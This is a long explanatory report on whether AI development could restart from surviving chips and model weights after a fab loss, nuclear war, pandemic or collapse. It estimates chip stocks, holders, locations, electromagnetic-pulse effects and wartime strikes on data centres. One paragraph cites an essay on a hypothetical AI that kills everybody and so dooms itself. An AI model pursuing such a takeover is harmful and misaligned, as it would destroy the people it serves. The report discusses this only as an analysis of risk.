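# Surviving AI Chips and Model Weights as the Basis for AI Development After a Catastrophe

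## Why might AI development restart from surviving chips and models?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the best of them. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the loss of those factories could cut off the supply for years. AI development might still restart, because data centres would hold chips from earlier deliveries, copies of trained models would remain on disks in many countries, and people would still have the papers, the code and some memory of how to build more models.

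The comparison with seed holds for trained models, which anyone with the file can copy, but not for chips. The stock of chips shrinks with each failure until someone gets a factory working again.

### Chips, factories and weights

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the enormous numbers of simple calculations used in AI, many of them at the same time. Common examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images on screens, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A fab is a factory that makes chips. Nvidia designs its accelerators but relies on other companies to make them, mainly TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer on which most of the world's advanced chip production depends.

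Developers use AI chips to produce models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written for about thirty governments, describes a model as a network of connected nodes in which every connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model gets something wrong. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers that fits in a file. Using that file to answer a question or write a program is called inference.

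Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the first and heaviest stage, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs for weeks or months. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that running one copy of the finished model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware. Inference, or running finished models, nevertheless uses most of the world's AI computing power, because millions of people use the models at once. Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business have put its share at 80 to 90 per cent, though those figures date from 2021 or earlier. The holders of surviving chips could therefore free capacity for training by serving fewer people, provided that the chips were in one place and had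 fast connections between them.

Chips and weights also differ as property. Computing power is a rivalrous good, meaning that while one person uses a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Sastry and colleagues add that whoever physically has a chip can exclude everyone else, by unplugging it if necessary. A legal owner on another continent could do little about that after a catastrophe, so "holder" fits the situation better than "owner". Trained models, data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost and without taking anything from the original. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy and alter an open-weights model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on their own machines outside the developer's sight or control. The paper treats this loss of control as a danger, but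 it may also protect against losing the technology altogether.

Chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about six years, to illustrate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would then have a failure every half hour. The six-year figure is close to AI Impacts' but does not measure a chip's lifespan, because a failure that interrupts a training run may not destroy the chip. It is also an assumption made for illustration, so it does not show how long hardware would last without spare parts.

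### Four levels of AI work

"Resuming AI development" can range from running a chatbot to surpassing the best AI laboratory from before the catastrophe, so it is useful to distinguish four levels.

*Running* a surviving model means loading it and using it. By the estimate above, a few dozen chips would be enough, and small models need far less hardware.

To *adapt* a surviving model is to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material to make it better at a particular job. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of radiological images. After a catastrophe, the material might be crop diseases or the repair records of a damaged power grid. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few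 as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to start from, it can spread the abilities of the best surviving model but can't directly exceed them.

To *match* is to repeat the largest training run from before the catastrophe, which takes either many chips or a long time. A run that took 100,000 chips three months would take 10,000 chips two and a half years, assuming the chips have enough memory and keep working.

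Advancing AI means going beyond anything that existed before. Until now, much of the progress has come from buying more chips. The computing power behind notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, while the GPU computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to growing clusters and budgets. Without new chips, that source of progress would be lost. Better methods could still bring progress, and there is some precedent. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models, came from researchers who had roughly the same data and computing power as their predecessors.

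The line between adapting an existing model and advancing AI is blurry. Improvements in AI come increasingly from further work on a model after pre-training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers. Given enough time, a group with surviving chips might use these methods to make an old model more capable than its original developers ever did, without repeating the compute-intensive pre-training.

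The word "frontier" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the best AI left after a catastrophe or the best that existed before it. Companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private, on a limited number of machines, and those weights could be lost with the machines. Open-weights models are more likely to survive because so many people hold copies. If only open-weights models survived, the world's best AI would be behind the previous best by the gap between open and closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this gap at "only several months", and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate of six months to a year. Both papers take their figures from work by the same researcher, Emberson, so the estimates are not independent. Even so, they suggest that losing every closed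 model would set back the capabilities of the world's best model by something like a year. The group with the best surviving model would then lead the world while still catching up to what AI could do before the catastrophe.

### Four catastrophes

Any restart of AI development would require chips, electricity, skilled people and, eventually, chip factories. Which of these are lost depends on the catastrophe.

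The mildest case is the loss of the leading fabs alone, which ends the supply of new chips but leaves the existing chips, the electricity and nearly all of the people in place. A blockade of Taiwan could idle the fabs there without damaging them. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that all fabs in Taiwan "require regular inputs of spare parts, gases, and chemicals from abroad".

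A nuclear war would kill many people, destroy or cut off some data centres and the chips in them, and disable large parts of the electricity grid. It would very probably also destroy the fabs or the specialised firms that equip them. The size of each loss would depend on the targets.

A pandemic would kill people without damaging chips, fabs, or power stations. But all of these need staff, so electricity or chip production could still fail for lack of operators.

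In a collapse lasting decades, fabs stop early, skilled people die or find other work, and the grid stays down. By the time anyone restores power, the chips may be useless.

One of these cases can lead to another. A blockade of Taiwan would begin as a loss of fabs and might end in nuclear war, and a bad enough war or pandemic could cause the long collapse. It is still useful to separate them because the surviving stock looks very different in each. Developers would have nearly all the installed chips and a working society after the loss of the fabs, but might have little more than books after decades of collapse.

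### A thin literature

Almost nobody has written on this question directly. What exists comes from people who were asking something nearby.

Perhaps the closest existing work is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which gives war as one reason AI able to do most human work might arrive later than many expect. War can destroy fabs, or the only sites that make some of their tools and optical parts. It can also halt the shipping that supplies fabs, remove the customers who pay for them, and divert existing chips to military use. According to the paper, losing thousands of AI experts to death, conscription or evacuation could also plausibly set the field back by years. These points all concern what war takes away, but the value of what survives is more relevant to whether AI development could restart.

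AI Impacts argues in an essay that an AI that killed everybody would doom itself, because humans run the grid, repair the machines and make the replacement chips, and much of the necessary skill is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship. Human survivors with a hall full of GPUs would be somewhat better off than that AI because they could do physical work and learn, but they would depend on the same supply chain. Losing the engineers' skill would probably be the harder problem for them, since even an undamaged fab would be hard to restart if its engineers had not survived.

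The programmer Simon Willison keeps a few open-weights models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and told *MIT Technology Review* that it was "like having a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Grace Huckins, who wrote the article, got a very small model to run on an old iPhone but didn't rate it highly. Willison's plan could achieve only the lowest of the four levels. Somebody with a working laptop and a way to charge it could run a model, but the stick wouldn't help them train a new one.

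Two other bodies of work touch on the subject. Philosophers have debated whether civilisation would have to go through the invention of advanced AI a second time after a collapse, and researchers have tried to model how far military strikes on data centres would delay advanced AI. Neither examines restarting from surviving chips and models, so most of the relevant evidence has to be adapted from other settings. For example, engineers study chip failures to keep large clusters busy when replacements arrive quickly.

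### The argument in six steps

Nobody appears to have published the case for a restart as a complete argument. Written out, it has six premises.

1. Enough AI chips survive the catastrophe.
2. The survivors can supply them with power, cooling and network connections.
3. The chips keep working for long enough to be of use.
4. Model weights survive, and so does the knowledge of how to use them and build more.
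5. Together these suffice for useful AI work.
6. New chips stay scarce for years.

If all six hold, AI work resumes on the surviving stock, and whoever holds that stock has a strong claim to lead it.

Whether these premises hold depends on the level of work as much as on the catastrophe. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. At the same rate, two dozen H100s would draw about 30 kilowatts, which a trailer-mounted diesel generator can provide. Survivors might easily be able to run a model in a country whose grid could not support a large training run. The premise about power could therefore be true for one purpose and false for another in the same year and place. The premise about sufficiency also depends on the level of work, so anyone who asserts it ought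 to say which level they mean.

The premises can also fail together, because a war that destroys data centres will usually damage the grid around them and kill some of the people who ran them. Weights are the partial exception, since copies are stored in many places.

Surviving chips would decide who leads AI development only if new chips stayed scarce for a good while. Developers could restart on old hardware even if the fabs recovered within a year, but new chips would soon far outnumber the old ones, and power would return to chipmakers. Yet the longer the fabs stay down, the more of the old chips fail. If AI Impacts' estimate that chips last five to seven years is roughly right, few would fail in a two-year shortage, but a fifteen-year shortage might outlast most of them. Surviving chips would matter most somewhere in between. The length of that period depends on how fast chips fail without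 spare parts and how fast people can rebuild a fab, both of which are hard to estimate.

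## How many AI chips exist, and who holds them?

No public register of AI chips exists. Chipmakers publish their revenue, a few buyers announce how many chips they have ordered, and analysts estimate the rest. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents what Epoch AI believes is the most complete public picture of the world's AI computing power. Other analysts, including Federal Reserve staff (2026), build on Epoch AI's data, so an error in it could appear in several sources that look independent.

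### Counting chips from sales

By the end of 2025 the main chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e), triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One H100e is the peak output of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e. The number of physical chips is therefore well below 20 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100e.

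Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. To estimate how many, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing hardware among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and the closely related H200), which would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

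Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but a Blackwell chip does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so if Huang's numbers are right, the model probably slightly underestimates the computing power Nvidia has sold.

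The evidence is thinner for other makers. Epoch AI infers Google's purchases of its own TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and places the manufacturing orders. Its Amazon estimate relies mainly on a figure the company disclosed, and its Huawei estimate on outside analysts. The count leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, smaller chip designers and anything Nvidia sold before 2022. Leaving out the older chips makes little difference to the total, because two-thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year.

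Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the servers then have to reach a data centre and be connected. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which suggests that the delay is shrinking.

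Between 4 and 8 million H100e, or 20 to 40 per cent of the total sold, may have been in assembly plants, warehouses and unfinished data halls at the end of 2025. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that this count excludes, though not all of it would have been finished chips. Some of the chips left after a catastrophe would still be in their packaging, and survivors would have to install them before using them.

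### The stock in 2026

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, which implies a total of roughly 31 million by the middle of 2026. This is an inference from two of Epoch AI's figures, and Epoch AI's own total may differ slightly.

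Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If that rate held through the summer, the total sold was near 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026.

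The date of a catastrophe would therefore matter almost as much as its severity. Chipmakers sold about 60 per cent of the mid-2026 stock in the preceding twelve months, so survivors of a disaster in June 2026 would have had more than twice as much hardware as survivors of the same disaster a year earlier. Their hardware would also have been newer, and most of it would have had years of use left if AI Impacts' estimate of a GPU's life is about right.

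H100e measures only peak arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. Li also uses an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works through long tasks, which takes account of memory and the links between chips as well. Capacity on that index grew 4.6 times in the same year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on Li's work, puts Nvidia's Blackwell chips at half of the peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of this inference capacity. One of the newest Blackwells can, by calculation, do eight times as much of this work as an H200. A test with a real model, Kimi K3, reached only about half the calculated speed, so the index may overstate what the new chips can do. Even so, survivors who wanted to run large models would do much better with a few racks of 2026 hardware than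 with older chips of the same total H100e.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the total, because it has its own TPUs as well as Nvidia chips. Meta had about 2.3 million. CoreWeave and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were far behind. At the end of 2025 xAI had about 550,000 H100e in two data centres at Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

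Epoch AI arrives at these shares partly by elimination. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but doesn't give each one's part. Epoch AI divides that half using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and Omdia, a market research firm, and checks whether the results fit what each company spends on equipment. The five companies' combined share is fairly reliable, but the split of Nvidia purchases between Amazon and Google, for example, is close to a guess.

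OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100e used by OpenAI, 1.6 million by Google DeepMind, 1.2 million by Anthropic, 1 million by Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million by SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1 to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its own laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

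Those medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the stock if 16 million were operating and 51 per cent if only 12 million were. Epoch AI judges that the five used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weights models, image and video generation, biology and robotics, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, which used about half of Meta's computing power in mid-2025. Survivors could presumably do without personalised posts and advertisements, so a good part of the stock could move to other work without switching off a leading AI model.

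### China and the smuggled chips

Estimates of China's chip holdings differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels since 2022. It estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, so the illegal supply may well exceed the legal one. China also makes its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series.

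ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips, and chips abroad that Chinese companies can use over the internet. One analyst added up the supply, another worked backwards from what China's models need, and they got nearly the same number. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

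A smuggled chip is missing from China's total and wrongly counted in another owner's. Epoch AI assumes that most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. If so, the world total is unaffected, but the "other owners" category includes an unknown number of chips that are really in China. Trade records give some idea of how large this error might be. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Separately, a Singaporean cloud provider is accused of holding tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it ordered from Nvidia.

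Epoch AI also draws on evidence from the resale market inside China, including sales contracts and photographs of the chips. It warns that some chips probably appear twice in the evidence, once when they left the legal supply chain and again when a dealer sold them. Its estimate of the number of smuggled chips could be too high or too low.

China's chips also tend to be less powerful. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying Epoch AI's import data, puts China's share of the world's AI chips since 2022 at 18 per cent by number but less than 10 per cent by computing power. After a catastrophe, people relying on these chips would have to power and maintain more of them for the same output.

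### Owner, tenant, operator and host country

Ownership describes who earns money from a chip while contracts, payments and networks work. Several parties can have a claim on the same machine. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site, and Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips. OpenAI uses the chips but, as far as Epoch AI knows, owns no part of the campus. Lenders may also have a claim, since companies sometimes borrow against their data centres.

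The owner of a chip holds legal title to it. The tenant, such as OpenAI at Abilene, has a contract and remote access. The operator employs the staff who hold the keys and replace broken parts, and may be the chip owner, the landlord or a contractor. The host country supplies the electricity and has the police and the army. Epoch AI's figures cover the owner and, in a separate data set, the tenant, but include little about operators. *AI Chip Owners* also omits location and assigns ownership without strict legal criteria.

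How much this matters depends on the catastrophe. If the world lost only its leading chip factories, courts would still enforce contracts and owners would still control their chips remotely. Tenants would be in a weaker position when their contracts ended, because chips would be harder to replace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, which would give it some time.

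After a nuclear war or during a long collapse, control of the chips would instead fall to the operator's staff on site, or to whichever authority could protect those staff and keep the power on. A tenant without a network connection couldn't use the chips, even with four years left on its contract, and an owner whose staff couldn't reach the building would have little more control. This is an inference from the physical control that Sastry and colleagues describe, and nobody has tested it for AI chips.

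Some arrangements would fail sooner than others. Google owns its chips, runs many of its own data centres and has its own AI laboratory, so losing outside contracts would affect it little. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites, which holds about 300,000 H100e. If contracts stopped working, SpaceXAI would regain control of those chips. Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries would lose access to them if the connection failed. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million therefore overstates what China would physically hold, by an amount that its own analysts can't determine. American cloud companies have the reverse problem because they often build data centres abroad, where foreign governments could take them over.

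### Where the chips are

Customs records are the best evidence of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* analyses imports and domestic production and finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and the other 18 per cent or so in the rest of the world. Applying these shares to a stock of 31 million H100e puts roughly 22 million in the United States, 3 million in China and 5 or 6 million elsewhere.

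The share of AI chips located in the United States is almost the same as the share the five largest American companies own, but this is a coincidence. Those companies keep some of their chips abroad, and CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and others also have large holdings in the United States.

Computing power is becoming more concentrated in the United States. According to Banyan Hill, the American share of each year's new computing power was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Europe and Japan have little by comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal, though they were once major powers in supercomputing. It also notes that a cluster's users may be in another country, because many clusters are rented out over the internet. If a catastrophe cut those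 connections, a cluster's location would do much more to determine who could use it.

Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was around 100,000 H100e. Abilene had reached about 510,000 H100e by March 2026. The world's largest AI data centre is now Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of its capacity.

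The chips are highly concentrated by company and country but much less so by site, which affects how many would survive an attack. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Adding the two Memphis sites and the roughly 250,000 H100e installed at Abilene by September 2025 gives 1.3 million H100e at four sites, or about a tenth of the operating stock.

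Most of the sites are also hard to find from public records. Epoch AI maps many of the largest AI data centres, but says its map covers only a minority of the world's computing power. For most chips, an outsider can identify the probable owner and country but not the building. Information about China is even worse, and Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese clusters they can verify as a lower bound.

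### Small clusters, universities and home computers

Small holdings are the least known. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips belongs to owners other than the five largest American companies, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and China's official buyers, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this share. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Some of it, probably overlapping with their holdings, belongs to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", national projects that governments promote and companies usually own. These projects accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

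No estimate gives a separate figure for universities or public laboratories. Some of AMD's chips went to scientific computing at places such as the American national laboratories, and Epoch AI counts those under "other" too.

The count excludes consumer machines. Data centres have brought in more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, but homes all over the world still contain a very large number of gaming cards. These cards have less memory than data-centre chips and lack the fast connections needed to train a large model together, but they can run small models, and an enemy could not destroy them all by striking data centres.

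The table below summarizes these holdings. Shares are of computing power sold by the end of 2025 unless noted otherwise, and several are rough calculations from Epoch AI's figures. The row for other owners is what remains after subtracting the rows above it.

| Type of holder | Estimated share | What it physically controls |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Chips in many large data centres, mostly in the United States, some of them in buildings that other companies own |
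| CoreWeave | About 4% | Its own chips, which it rents to others |
| SpaceXAI | About 3% | Two large sites in Memphis, one of them rented to Anthropic |
| Holders in China | About 10%, by location, from 2022 to mid-2026 | Legal imports, domestic chips and an uncertain number of smuggled ones, but none of the chips rented abroad |
| Smaller cloud companies, national projects, Tesla, universities and laboratories | About 12%, by subtraction | Small and medium-sized clusters in many countries |
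| OpenAI and Anthropic, as tenants | 15–20% of operating chips, already included above | Almost no chips, only remote access to other companies' machines |
| Assemblers, shippers and installers | 20–40%, already included above | Chips that buyers have paid for but can't yet use |
| Owners of home computers | Not counted | Gaming cards that can run small models |

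## How many chips would survive, and could they be switched on?

Of the four catastrophes, only nuclear war would destroy large numbers of chips outright. But surviving chips would still need electricity, cooling, software and people to maintain them, and these may be harder to find than the chips.

### Blast and fire

A 100-kiloton warhead, a common size in modern arsenals, knocks down most ordinary buildings within about three kilometres, and its heat can start fires further out. One accurate warhead would therefore destroy even a very large AI campus. Four of the thousands of warheads that the United States and Russia own could destroy the chips at Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle, which make up a tenth of the operating stock.

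Whether anyone would target data centres depends on what the war was about. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already have good reason to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a physical strike on its data centres. They also advise governments to build data centres far from cities. Chips in remote places would be fairly safe in a war aimed at cities and military bases, but would be among the first targets in a war that began over AI.

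Suppose a war destroyed 90 per cent of the roughly 25 million H100e in the United States and China in mid-2026, and none of the 5 or 6 million elsewhere. About 8 million H100e would remain, slightly more than chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2024. If half the chips elsewhere were lost too, about 5 million would be left. The percentages are invented, but on these assumptions a war could destroy most AI chips without making them rare by the standards of a few years earlier. The remaining chips would be scattered across many smaller sites, however, and smoke or water might have ruined some of them.

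### The electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere causes no blast damage on the ground, but it produces an electromagnetic pulse over a very large area. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI 2019), which is largely funded by American electricity companies, divides the pulse into three phases.

The first phase, E1, peaks within a few billionths of a second. At the worst-placed point on the ground it reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which can damage electronics and cause sparks across the insulators on power lines. The second phase, E2, resembles a nearby lightning strike. It reaches only about 100 volts per metre, and EPRI expects it to do no harm to the transmission system. E3 is far weaker, at tens of volts per kilometre, and behaves like a severe solar storm.

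E3 is dangerous to power grids because its electric field can add up to thousands of volts along a hundred kilometres of power line. This voltage drives a slowly changing current through transformers designed for ordinary alternating current. Horton, Schenkman and Greenwood explain in a report for EPRI that the extra current saturates a transformer's iron core during part of each cycle, so the transformer heats up and draws more reactive power, the part of the supply that maintains magnetic fields in electrical equipment. If too many transformers do this at once, the grid's voltage collapses. Across a server rack two metres tall, the same field amounts to a small fraction of a volt, so E3 couldn't damage a chip directly, though it could cut off the chip's electricity.

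According to EPRI, E1 could damage equipment either by striking it directly or by inducing surges in the cables connected to it. Almost all of its energy is at frequencies below about 100 megahertz, where waves are at least three metres long. Such waves pass poorly through the small ventilation holes in a steel server case, so a chip in a rack probably has some protection against direct exposure. Cables are a bigger worry because long power feeds and copper wires, unlike optical fibre, pick up the pulse and carry it indoors. In a data centre, the pulse would most likely damage power supplies and the electronics that control pumps and chillers. Losing these would stop the chips without destroying them. This is an inference from the physics, since the tests described below used grid equipment and cars rather than AI servers.

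EPRI spent three years testing equipment and modelling the American transmission system, using scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019). It found that surges through cables could damage or disrupt the grid's electronics. Digital relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, mostly withstood direct exposure to the pulse. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) quotes the finding that possible damage to large transformers was "minimal". EPRI (2017) had already concluded that a single burst would put only a limited number of them at risk of overheating.

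EPRI estimated that E3 alone could still collapse the grid's voltage across several states or more, depending on where the weapon exploded, but none of its scenarios caused a nationwide grid collapse. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the research doesn't support the idea of a national blackout lasting many months or years.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, which brought together nearly 200 people from the American armed forces, government, universities and industry, reviewed the study soon after its release and disagreed with it. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warns that a government relying on EPRI's methods and conclusions would fail to protect the grid properly. EPRI's funders would have to pay for much of that protection, which is a reason to read its reassurances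 with some care. EPRI has also pointed out a large gap in its own work. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI engineer Randy Horton said the research had covered only the transmission system, while a real pulse "would hit everything", including power stations.

These results fall well short of supporting the popular claim that a pulse would destroy nearly all electronics. That claim often starts from official lists of equipment that is only "potentially vulnerable". The US EMP Commission, a panel set up by Congress that took a grave view of the threat to the grid, exposed 37 cars to simulated pulses for its 2008 report. The cars that were switched off showed no effects. Three running engines stopped, at field strengths of about 30,000 volts per metre or more, and a driver could have restarted them.

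Cars are an imperfect comparison for servers, and a data centre has far more cable attached to it. Still, the evidence suggests that most AI chips would be intact, while an unknown number of the power supplies and control systems around them would be damaged. The disagreement between EPRI and its critics affects estimates of how long the electricity would be off more than estimates of how many chips would survive.

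### Data centres hit in war

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence of what weapons do to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March that year, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

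The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power supply, and in some places the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. A second group of AWS data centres in Bahrain failed in April, taking Amazon's whole cloud region there offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering the data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. AWS was still working on the other two zones and replacing damaged equipment.

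AWS's updates describe lost data and services but not how many machines still work, so we can't use them to determine how many chips survive a drone strike. They show that a wealthy company with access to new parts couldn't get a damaged site running again in six months. Most customers were less badly affected. After the first strikes, AWS advised them to move, and The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most did so before the second Bahraini failure.

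Missiles and bombs leave less intact than drones do. Sharif University of Technology (2026) in Tehran says an American-Israeli air strike on 6 April destroyed servers at its computing centre and decades of research data. In Ukraine, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup on 19 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Both accounts come from the victims, who had no obvious way to salvage much.

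The most useful case for AI is Yandex, the Russian internet company. Ukrainian drones hit its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October 2026, and the ones at Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days. Sasovo housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers. Together they had 2,688 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the 2021 specifications cited in Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). An A100 does 8-bit arithmetic at about a third of the speed of an H100, so the two machines amount to fewer than 1,000 H100e. Even so, one of them was the most powerful supercomputer Russia had publicly disclosed.

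Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), republished from the science news outlet T-invariant, reports that four specialists thought Yandex's servers had been badly damaged. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which a fire would have filled with soot. Carbon conducts electricity, so soot particles can short-circuit the contacts on a circuit board, while other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists expected cleaning to take months. Replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, because sanctions prevent Russian companies from buying them normally.

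On 26 October Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. It was still setting them up there, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), and The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes a statement about the machines being "brought back online" in future. Yandex has reasons to reassure its customers and to deny Ukraine a success, and the specialists were reasoning about a fire they hadn't inspected, so neither account deserves much confidence until the machines are running again.

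Yandex also comes closest so far to being a company that has AI chips but can't buy more. It responded by moving the chips, which was easier because its three machines work independently. Survivors of a larger war might also move chips to wherever there was power. They would be wise to check for soot first, since smoke from burning cities could reach data centres far from any explosion. Many of the newest AI chips use liquid cooling, which the specialists say gives better protection because it depends less on outside air.

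The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre to a strike on 23 September while its staff were sheltering elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres but not three in four days, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). In a nuclear war, even spare capacity in three other countries might not be enough.

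### Pandemic and collapse

Data centres are heavily automated, so one that lost its staff to a pandemic might run for days or weeks until a power cut or a failed pump stopped it. Server chips shut themselves down when they overheat, so most would be undamaged.

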